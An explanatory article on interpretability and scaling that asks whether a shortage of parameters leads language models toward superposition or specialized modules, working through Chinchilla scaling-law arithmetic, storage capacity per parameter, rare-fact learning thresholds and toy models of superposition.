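# Does a shortage of parameters push language models toward superposition or toward specialized modules?

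## Features, neurons and modules: what the question is

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The amount they can store is limited, and researchers measure this storage capacity in bits per parameter. A model has a parameter shortage when its data contain more than it can store, so that extra parameters would lower its loss (the error of its predictions).

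Language models are normally short of parameters, because parameters cost money to train and run. In compute-optimal training, developers choose the model size and the amount of data that together give the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. A larger model would fit the same data better, but training it on that data would exceed the budget. Developers make the shortage worse when they overtrain a small model, which means training it on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size, usually to make it cheap to run.

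Researchers disagree about how a shortage of parameters affects the inside of a network. Some think it makes the network pack many features into the same dimensions and neurons, which is called superposition. Others think it makes parts of the network divide the work and form specialized modules. The terms are easier to define with an example, a small model that must handle both chemistry and French.

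### The parts of a network

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Possible examples are "the text is in French", "this noun is feminine" and "the passage names an acid". A stricter definition is hard to find. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that people can interpret, is too narrow because a network might detect something real that nobody has a name for. They settled loosely on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that it is slightly circular. Another drawback for the present question is that this definition assumes larger networks give features separate neurons, which is one of the points in dispute.

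Between its layers the model passes along a vector, a list of *m* numbers, and *m* is the model's width. The usual hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in this *m*-dimensional space. If feature *i* is active with strength *f*ᵢ, the network adds *f*ᵢ times a fixed vector *w*ᵢ, and the whole vector is the sum

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*_d *w*_d

where *d* is the number of features. A later layer can read a feature by measuring how far *h* points along its direction. The reading is exact if all the directions stand at right angles to one another, but a space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* such directions. Not everything need fit this picture. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite evidence that some models arrange days and months in circles, which take two dimensions each, though researchers still contest how to interpret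 the circles.

A neuron is one hidden unit in the network's feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. It takes a weighted sum of the entries of *h*, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function. A simple and common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then multiplies its output by a fixed vector and adds the result back into *h*. Because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, it favors, to some degree, features that line up with single neurons. Nothing similar favors features that line up with single entries of *h*, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model. It therefore makes sense to ask what a neuron detects, but very little sense to ask this of a single entry of *h*.

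A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, such as acids. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as acids and the French subjunctive. In early surveys, few neurons seemed to have a simple description. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Its short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. An explanation can also fail because the explainer is poor, so this figure is weak evidence about how many neurons are polysemantic.

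A module is a group of neurons or weights that does one job and can be removed with little harm to other jobs. If the example model has a chemistry module, deleting it ruins the model's chemistry but does little harm to its French. Specialization is the degree to which different parts of a network do different jobs. Identifying a module requires a removal test, because a cluster of neurons that fire on chemistry texts might matter just as much for French. Dividing a model into separate blocks doesn't guarantee modules either. In a mixture of experts, each layer has many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router uses a few of them for each token. The design doesn't require any one expert to handle chemistry.

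Whether modules exist matters to a developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability. A chemistry module could be removed without damaging the rest of the model. If the chemistry is spread over neurons that also serve French, removing them all damages the French too, and removing fewer leaves some chemistry behind. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested current methods for making a trained model forget hazardous knowledge and found that most appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Developers can instead separate the capability during training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, steered a language into dedicated parameters in one model and biology in another, then set those parameters to zero. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, did something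 similar with added modules, in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In both cases the training method created the modules, so neither result shows whether a shortage of parameters would create them on its own.

### Three kinds of sharing

Chemistry and French can share parts of a network in three ways: their features can overlap in direction, one neuron can help represent features of both, or both can use the same computation. People often confuse these, but much of the argument about superposition depends on distinguishing them.

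A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which the vector *h* has a single entry. In the French and chemistry example, the network writes +1 for French, −1 for chemistry and 0 for neither. Two ReLU neurons read the result, one taking *h* and the other −*h*. The first fires on a French novel and the second on an English chemistry paper. On a French chemistry paper, the two contributions cancel, so *h* is 0 and the model detects neither feature. Interference is the error that one active feature causes in the reading of another whose direction overlaps with it, as happens here.

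The error from interference depends on feature sparsity, or how rarely each feature is active. Suppose each of the two features is present in 1% of texts, independently of the other. Both are then present in one text in 10,000, and the expected squared error, summed over both features, is 0.0002. A network that used its only dimension for French and always output zero for chemistry would have an error of 0.01, fifty times as much. Without the ReLU, the best linear reading recovers only half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

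Feature capacity puts a number on the sharing. It is the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself, between 0 and 1, and the formula is

*C*ᵢ = |*w*ᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. French and chemistry get one half each here. As *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) points out, the capacities of all features together cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so a gain for one feature can mean a loss for another.

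In this small network, one neuron detects French and the other detects chemistry, so neither is polysemantic, even though the two features lie along the same dimension. Feature directions can therefore overlap without any neuron responding to unrelated features, at least when there are enough neurons for all the features. If the features also outnumber the layer's neurons, and each feature still has a direction among those neurons, some neurons must respond to several features.

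Conversely, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a model has two neurons, and French drives only the first and chemistry only the second. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron's value depends on both features, and an observer who looks at neurons one at a time will call them polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere, and rotating back restores one feature per neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves show that superposition is the cause. Training could plausibly produce such an arrangement even when the model has neurons to spare. If French and chemistry seldom occur together, mixing them in a neuron does so little harm that noise in training may outweigh the pressure to separate them, a possibility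 that *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* raises.

Reusing a computation is different from overlapping directions or mixing meanings in one neuron. A chemical formula such as Ca(OH)₂ contains a bracket that has to close, and so does a bracketed aside in a French novel, so both tasks need the feature "a bracket is open". If the network gives this feature its own dimension and neuron, no directions overlap and the neuron has one meaning. This is not superposition, because no unrelated features share space, and even a network with unlimited room would gain little from building the bracket detector twice. Overlap and mixed neurons can also occur without reuse, as in the two small networks above, where French and chemistry shared no computation.

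Reuse is nevertheless easy to mistake for polysemanticity. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to handle two unrelated topics if we look only at its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. Reuse can also hide a division of labour. Removing the bracket neuron makes the model worse at both chemistry and French, so being unable to separate two tasks cleanly is not in itself evidence that their features are in superposition.

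### What a network short of room could do

If the chemistry and French texts contain more useful features than the small model can give separate dimensions or neurons, training could leave out the rare ones, such as the past historic (a verb tense found mostly in written French) or the names of obscure compounds. It could also keep them by having unrelated features share dimensions or neurons. The tiny networks that Elhage and colleagues trained did one or the other, depending on how sparse the features were.

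A third possibility is that the model stores coarser features, with one neuron for "chemical substance" instead of separate ones for acids, salts and solvents. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that image networks do this when capacity is limited, with one car neuron representing many kinds of car.

The network could also divide the work, with chemistry in one set of neurons and French in another. Unlike the other options, division frees no room by itself, because two groups of fifty neurons take up as much room as one group of a hundred. It saves room only if the undivided network would have done the same work in several places, so anyone who expects a shortage of parameters to produce modules has to explain where that duplication comes from.

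Each response predicts something different for an observer who compares a small model with a large one, trained on the same texts.

| Response | In the small model | In the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Drop rare features | No trace of the past historic; the features that remain are clean | The past historic appears, with a direction of its own |
| Pack unrelated features together | The past historic is readable, with errors when an overlapping feature is active; many neurons fire for arbitrary mixtures | Less overlap and fewer mixed neurons, unless new features use up the added room |
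| Store coarser features | One neuron for all chemical substances; the model confuses acids with salts, but not with verbs | Separate neurons for acids, salts and solvents |
| Divide the work | Removing one group of neurons costs the chemistry and spares the French | A weaker division, if scarcity was what caused it |

The rows are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. A linear probe (a simple linear readout fitted to the activations) may score poorly on the past historic even if the model has not dropped it. Shi and colleagues caution that a low probe score need not mean that a feature is absent, and in the one-dimensional example the linear readout stays poor however well the ReLU neurons perform. Coarse neurons and mixed neurons both fire on many different things, so telling them apart requires judging whether those things are related. Comparing independently trained models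 is a less subjective check. A sensible broad category should appear in each of them, but there is no reason to expect an arbitrary mixture to recur.

A model can also respond in several ways at once. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) assume that features compete for a limited number of neurons, and that some features in a network end up isolated, some mixed and some unrepresented. They also assume that a larger network takes on new features at least as fast as it gains neurons. If that is right, a large model can have more neurons with isolated features and more with mixed features than a small one, and we can learn little about either group from an average over all its neurons.

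Superposition and modules are also compatible up to a point, since a chemistry module could hold its own features in superposition. The conflict is over which features overlap. When only one of two overlapping features is active, it disturbs the reading of the other, but a ReLU can often filter out that disturbance, as it does in the one-dimensional example. Errors are harder to filter out when both features are active together. Acids and salts often appear in the same passage, but acids and the French past historic tense hardly ever do, so a chemistry feature would probably suffer less interference if it overlapped with a French feature than with another chemistry feature. A network that packed its features only to keep interference low would therefore tend to overlap features from different subjects, which separate modules would have to keep apart.

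## How short of parameters compute-optimal and overtrained models are

To weigh these possibilities, it helps to know how large the shortage is in real models. A formula that developers use to plan training runs gives an estimate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They modeled the final loss as

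*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the results. Researchers usually call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model that the team built to test its conclusions.

*E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. The parameter term, *A*/*N*^α, is the extra loss of the best possible transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with *N* parameters. The data term, *B*/*D*^β, is the extra loss from training on a limited sample for a limited number of steps. No model can get below *E*, so the reducible loss is the sum of the parameter term and the data term.

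The parameter term shrinks as *N* grows but never reaches zero, so by this formula every model is somewhat short of parameters. The term reflects limits on both what a network can store and what computations it can carry out, and the formula doesn't separate the two.

### Balancing parameters against tokens

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The compute budget is therefore *C* ≈ 6*ND*, and a developer who doubles the size of a model without raising the budget has to halve the tokens. Substituting *D* = *C*/(6*N*) into the loss and setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives the best compromise:

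α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

At this point a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much from its extra parameters as it would lose from the missing tokens. Solving for the two quantities gives

*N* = *G*(*C*/6)^(β/(α+β)) and *D* = (1/*G*)(*C*/6)^(α/(α+β)), where *G* = (α*A*/β*B*)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, *N* and *D* both grow as the square root of compute, so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget and can serve as a rule of thumb.

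The usual estimate of the compute-optimal ratio is 20 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at it by training models of various sizes for various lengths of time and finding which size had the lowest loss for each amount of compute. They estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters on 205 billion. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much compute as the earlier model Gopher, which had four times the parameters but was trained on about a fifth of the tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad test of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher.

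The constants in the original paper did not agree with this rule. They were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, α = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28, and they imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors of a published graph and fitted the formula again. Their version is

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

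and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, like the other methods. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the training runs when it should have added them up, and the published value of β had lost accuracy in rounding. The original team confirmed the mistake in the procedure.

The Chinchilla rule has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately distorted the parameter counts behind it and found that the main results withstood sizable errors. However, the rule leaves out the compute needed to run the model after training, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters may be lower for better data.

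### What overtraining does to the loss

The corrected constants allow a comparison between Chinchilla and a heavily overtrained model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the figures for Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024). Losses are in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter term | 0.081 | 0.173 |
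| Data term | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Parameter term as a share of reducible loss | 52% | 85% |
| Predicted loss | 1.974 | 2.022 |
| Gain from doubling the parameters | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| Gain from doubling the tokens | 0.017 | 0.007 |

The parameter term makes up about half of Chinchilla's reducible loss because, at the compute optimum, its share is β/(α+β), or 51%, whatever the budget. Compute-optimal models are therefore substantially short of parameters at every scale, although this term shrinks as they grow.

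The overtrained model is much shorter of parameters than Chinchilla. It takes about a fifth more compute to train and still has a higher predicted loss. Even with unlimited training tokens, its predicted loss would fall to 1.990, which is higher than Chinchilla's with 1.4 trillion. The same compute, used optimally, could have trained a model of about 81 billion parameters to a predicted loss of 1.968.

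Overtraining worsens the shortage of parameters because the developer puts compute into extra tokens instead of a larger model. In the formula, extra tokens shrink the data term but leave the parameter term unchanged, so only a larger model could remove most of the remaining reducible loss. For the 8-billion-parameter model, doubling the parameters would reduce the loss about five times as much as doubling the tokens.

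These percentages are rough. Fifteen trillion tokens is thirty times the length of the longest run used to fit the formula, and Meta used different text and a different tokenizer. Adding two separate terms may also be too simple. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which model size and data interact. On one large set of training runs, its error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when extrapolating to larger models, and less than half when extrapolating to more tokens. The percentages also depend on the constants. With the original ones, the parameter term's share would be 34% for Chinchilla and 68% for the smaller model. The share still roughly doubles, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the correction.

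### Tokens per parameter in recent models

Developers now routinely train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a figure of roughly 1,900 for Llama 3 8B.

A mixture of experts has two ratios because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) give both the total and per-token parameter counts for their models, and *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives them for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Google's Gemma 3 12B is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Its training figures appear in *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). The table also includes a smaller research model from *EMO* (2026).

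| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2025 | 12 billion | 12 billion | 12 trillion | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 36 trillion | 1,180 | 10,900 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| EMO | 2026 | 14 billion | 1 billion | 1.05 trillion | 75 | 1,050 |
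| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |

Every model in the table was trained on far more than 20 tokens per active parameter. Per total parameter, the two largest are close to 20 and the small ones are still well above it. The rule comes from dense models, so neither ratio shows exactly how overtrained a mixture of experts is. Storage seems to depend mainly on total parameters, although compute depends mainly on active ones. In *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), models with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token, yet stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than dense models of the same total size.

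More recent results support this. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes to read truth from models' activations, and compared mixtures of experts with dense models of the same families. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, had a probe error of 0.044. The trend for dense models predicted 0.028 at its total size and 0.089 at its active size. It therefore behaved like a dense model somewhat smaller, on a logarithmic scale, than its total size. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data, which makes sense if inactive experts add room for memorizing. Total parameters are therefore probably a better guide than active parameters to how short of storage a model is, and by that measure Qwen3-30B-A3B is far shorter of storage than Kimi K2.

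The developers of the leading closed models do not publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders cannot calculate these ratios. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tries to infer the sizes of these models from the number of facts they can recall. This requires knowing how much a parameter can store.

### How much a parameter can store

To measure how much a language model can store, Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models on sentences stating these details. Because the details were random, they could calculate from a model's accuracy how many bits it must have stored. Each person's details come to about 48 bits. GPT-2-type models stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million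 parameters can store the details of roughly four million of these people.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of random strings, which contain no patterns. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. They then measured how far each model could compress its own training set. The amount a model memorized rose with the size of the set until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added precision held no data.

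The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the experiment. A fact may take more parameters to store than a random string with the same information content, because the model has to retrieve the fact even when a question uses different words. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test with its own small transformers and got only about 0.8 bits per parameter. But in all three experiments, the amount stored grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

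These capacities are small compared with a modern training set. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Chinchilla could store about 250 billion bits, or one bit for every 5.6 training tokens. Llama 3 8B could store 29 billion bits, or one for every 520 tokens. The loss formula predicts that encoding Llama 3 8B's training text would take about 2.9 bits per token, even using the model's own predictions. The total would be about 44 trillion bits, some 1,500 times what the model can store.

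That comparison exaggerates the shortage. About 90% of those bits belong to *E*, the part of text that no amount of learning makes predictable, and storing them helps a model little if it won't see the same passage again. Estimates of the amount of useful knowledge also vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together hold fewer than 14 billion bits, which a model with 7 billion parameters could store. But Lu and colleagues, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimate that memorizing every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters with 100 passes through the data. The loss formula is better evidence of a shortage than either estimate because it reflects how the loss changed when developers added parameters.

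Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text, where general patterns are useful. These models memorized individual samples until they were full. With still more data, they memorized less of each sample and got better at predicting new text. Morris and colleagues suggest this may be because a full model has to share information between samples. Learning the French rule for forming plurals instead of storing every plural separately is an example of this sharing, which is reuse rather than superposition.

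### Rare facts that small models never learn

A model can also save capacity by not learning some of its training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models of various sizes on a mixture of ordinary web text and invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. Models below a certain size learned almost none of the biographies, and models slightly above it learned most of them. By contrast, when a model trains on biographies alone, the number it can store grows in proportion to its parameters.

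The share of biographies in the mixture had a similar threshold. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies plus web text had near-zero accuracy when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the tokens, and its accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model trained on four times as many biographies, accuracy was still near zero when they made up 30% of the tokens but reached 80% when they made up 40%.

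Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the tokens, the team trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times, but the model's accuracy stayed near zero. A lack of capacity for the biographies alone cannot explain this, because 320,000 biographies at 48 bits each take up about 15 million bits, and the model could store about 140 million by Allen-Zhu and Li's measure.

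Gu and colleagues explain the result by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes whatever is worth most for the room it needs. Suppose that a fact comes up in a fraction *f* of all predictions. Storing one bit of it then lowers the average loss by *f* bits. The same room could go to patterns in the web text, whose value falls as the model gets larger, because a large model has already stored the most useful ones. If the loss on web text follows a power law with exponent α in the model's capacity *M*, the value of one more bit there is proportional to 1/*M*^(α+1). The model should learn the fact only if *f* is above that value, so the threshold frequency is

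*f* ∝ 1/*M*^(α+1)

The team tested this by making some biographies much more common than others. Their fit to the loss on web text gave α ≈ 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. They measured 1.152, which means a model ten times larger can learn facts about fourteen times rarer. They found a similar power law in three families of open models, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often a fact appears in training.

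The account also implies, counterintuitively, that discarding some of the biographies should help, because the rest can then appear more often. A 410-million-parameter model that had learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies reached 37% accuracy when the team kept only half of them. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy was almost zero.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk text gave a milder result. When seven eighths of the tokens were junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge, but after 1,000 exposures they stored only 1.3 times less. Web text may do more lasting damage because it contains patterns worth storing, which compete with the facts for parameters, whereas junk mostly slows learning.

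This is good evidence that small models drop rare facts, and Gu and colleagues saw the same threshold in a simple arithmetic task, calculating the slope of a line. It is weaker evidence that small models drop rare features, because a fact can be a link between features that the model needs anyway. For example, a model that forgets which acid a factory produces may still represent the acid and the factory as separate directions. Forgetting the fact frees some weights, but not necessarily a dimension.

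### Weights, neurons and width

The loss formula shows that parameters are scarce, but not how a network uses them. A model that never overlaps any features could follow the same formula. Suppose that the *k*-th most common fact appears with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+α), that every fact takes the same number of parameters to store, and that a model stores the most common facts until it is full. If it can store *K* facts, its extra loss comes from all the rarer ones, whose frequencies add up to roughly a constant times 1/*K*^α. Since *K* is proportional to the parameter count *N*, the extra loss has the form *A*/*N*^α. Superposition could also produce a power law, and some researchers trace the Chinchilla exponent to interference between features in a limited width, so the shape of the loss curve is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

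A small model is short of weights, neurons and width, which limit different things. The number of weights limits how many facts and computations the model can store. The number of neurons limits how many features can have their own neuron, and the width limits how many feature directions can be at right angles to each other. The formula contains only the total number of parameters, and in ordinary models all three quantities grow together.

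Parameters, neurons and width grow at different rates, however. One model listed by Hoffmann and colleagues has 73 million parameters, a width of 640 and 2,560 neurons in each of its 10 layers. Another has 6.8 billion parameters, a width of 3,584 and 14,336 neurons in each of its 40 layers. The larger model has 93 times as many parameters and 22 times as many neurons, but is only 5.6 times as wide. Parameters grow fastest because most weights connect a number in one list to a number in another, so doubling both the width and the neurons per layer roughly quadruples the number of weights.

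Measurements of storage mainly reflect a model's weights rather than its neurons. Morris and colleagues found that a model with 8 layers and a width of 128 stored 3.49 bits per parameter, and one with 2 layers and a width of 256 stored 3.66. The two had similar numbers of parameters, but in the usual GPT-2 design the second would have half as many neurons. Allen-Zhu and Li removed the MLP layers completely, and with them all the neurons in the sense used here, and the models still stored close to 2 bits per parameter. A network can therefore be short of storage without being short of neurons in particular, and its bits per parameter are weak evidence of whether its neurons are polysemantic.

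A larger model could be more crowded with features than a small one. If the number of features grew in proportion to the parameters, the 6.8-billion-parameter model would have about 17 times as many features per dimension as the 73-million-parameter model, and about 4 times as many per neuron. Nobody has established that features grow this fast, but if they do, adding parameters would reduce the shortage that the loss formula measures while increasing the competition for directions.

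## How a network with too few dimensions shares them among features

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to study the competition for directions in isolation. Researchers have to guess what a language model's features are, but in the toy model they choose the features, so they can check exactly which ones a trained network keeps and which of those overlap.

The input is a list *x* of *d* numbers, each the strength of one feature. A feature is active with probability *p*, and its strength is then a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Otherwise its strength is 0. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers,

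*h* = *Wx*

where the matrix *W* has one column *w*ᵢ for each feature, so *h* is the usual sum of feature directions. The network then tries to recover the list:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ measures how far it points along each feature's direction, and *b* holds one adjustable constant per feature, called a bias. Training chooses *W* and *b* to minimize the average of

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

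where the importance *I*ᵢ is a weight that the experimenters assign to feature *i*.

This setup makes strong assumptions. The features are known in advance, and in the basic version they are sparse and independent. The only task is to reproduce the input, whereas a language model has to compute new features and can ignore any that don't help it predict the next token. The width is fixed, and nothing else is scarce. *W* has a full column for every feature, and the experimenters can generate as much data as they like. The model can therefore show how a network divides too few dimensions among features, but not whether a shortage of parameters leaves a network with too few dimensions.

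### Why a linear model keeps only the top *m* features

Without the ReLU, overlapping features never pays. Suppose that the features are independent and each has variance σ². Once the biases have corrected the averages, the expected loss is

σ² Σᵢ *I*ᵢ [(1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)²]

The first term in the brackets is the loss of feature *i*'s own signal, which is zero if *w*ᵢ has length 1. The second is the interference from the other features. Sparsity affects only σ², which multiplies the whole loss, so making the features rarer cannot change which *W* is best.

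If a network has two dimensions for five equally important features, keeping two at right angles and dropping the other three gives a loss of 3σ². Spacing five vectors of length 1 evenly around a circle gives a loss of 7.5σ², the lowest possible for five vectors of that length according to a bound that Shi and colleagues review. Shortening the vectors can reduce the loss to 3σ² but no lower, because two numbers can capture at most two features' worth of variance. Overlapping the features is therefore never better than dropping three of them. If some features are more important than others, the best choice is to keep only the most important ones, one per dimension. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this with 20 features in five dimensions, each feature 30% less important than the one before. The linear model kept the first five at every level of sparsity.

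### What the ReLU changes

The ReLU can remove interference if the features are rarely active together. Suppose only feature *i* is active, with strength *t*. The reading of another feature *j* is then *t*(*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ) + *b*ⱼ, and the correct value is zero. If the two directions point away from each other, the product is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, so the overlap causes no error. If they point slightly toward each other, a small negative bias has the same effect. The bias also weakens the true signals, and trained networks compensate with longer vectors.

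Three features, for example, fit into two dimensions if their vectors are 120 degrees apart. When one is active with strength *t*, the readings are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2, and the ReLU recovers the input exactly. But if all three are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel and *h* is zero, just as it is when no feature is active. Shi and colleagues point out that no method of reading *h* could tell those two cases apart.

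Sparsity now matters because it determines how often such collisions happen. With 20 independent features and *p* = 0.01, about nine in ten of the inputs that have any active feature have only one. The loss then depends mostly on those inputs, where features can overlap without adding to the loss. When Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU version of their 20-feature network on dense features, it kept the same five most important features as the linear model. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them. It first placed less important features in opposite pairs, and made the most important ones share dimensions only when the features were sparser still.

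### Two features in one dimension

We can calculate the trade-off exactly for two equally important features in one dimension. The features are again French and chemistry, but their strengths now vary between 0 and 1.

The network can give the whole dimension to French, so that *W* = [1, 0], and drop chemistry. French then has no error. The best constant guess for chemistry is its average strength, *p*/2, and the expected squared error of that guess is the variance of the feature. The average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so dropping chemistry costs

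*p*/3 − *p*²/4

Alternatively, the network can store the two in opposite directions as before, with *W* = [1, −1] and no bias. Errors then occur only when both features are active. Suppose that French has strength 0.8 and chemistry 0.3. Then *h* = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 for French and 0 for chemistry, so each is too low by 0.3. Whenever both features are active, each error equals the smaller of the two strengths. The average square of the smaller of two such random numbers is 1/6, and there are two errors, so if *q* is the probability that both features are active, sharing costs

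*q*/3

If the features are independent, *q* = *p*², and sharing gives a lower loss than dropping a feature whenever *p*²/3 < *p*/3 − *p*²/4, which simplifies to *p* < 4/7. At *p* = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 with sharing and about 0.031 with dropping. At *p* = 0.01, the loss from dropping is about a hundred times as large, because it falls roughly in proportion to *p* while the loss from sharing falls with *p*².

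The threshold depends on how the strengths are distributed. For features that are either on or off, the same comparison gives *p* < 1/3. The reason for sharing applies to networks of any width. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, start from a network that represents *m* features at right angles and drops the rest. If the features are independent and rare, adding one more feature directly opposite an existing one always lowers the loss. In this model, a network with too few dimensions for its rare features should therefore always use some superposition.

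### From dropped to shared to dedicated

Elhage and colleagues mapped the outcomes by training ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance. They kept the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10. They called the result a phase diagram, by analogy with the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam.

The losses above give approximate boundaries for the diagram. If the second feature has importance *r*, the loss is *r*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4) from dropping it, *p*/3 − *p*²/4 from dropping the first, and (1 + *r*)*p*²/6 from sharing. Sharing gives the lowest loss when *r* is between 2*p*/(4 − 5*p*) and (4 − 5*p*)/(2*p*).

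| Probability *p* that a feature is active | Second feature dropped | The two share the dimension | Second feature has the dimension to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | *r* below 1 | never | *r* above 1 |
| 0.5 | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.5 | above 1.5 |
| 0.3 | below 0.24 | 0.24 to 4.2 | above 4.2 |
| 0.1 | below 0.06 | 0.06 to 17.5 | above 17.5 |
| 0.01 | below 0.005 | 0.005 to 198 | above 198 |

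As a feature becomes more important, it goes from being dropped, to sharing dimensions with other features, to having a dimension to itself. Dense features don't share, so they are either dropped or given their own dimension. Very sparse features share dimensions almost regardless of how much they differ in importance.

The trained networks followed this pattern, and several other groups reproduced it. The boundaries are less sharp than the table suggests, because real training isn't limited to these three solutions. In a comment published with the original paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases. He found that the best weights sometimes change gradually where the simple comparison predicts a jump. He also found a fourth solution, in which two dense and important features point in almost the same direction.

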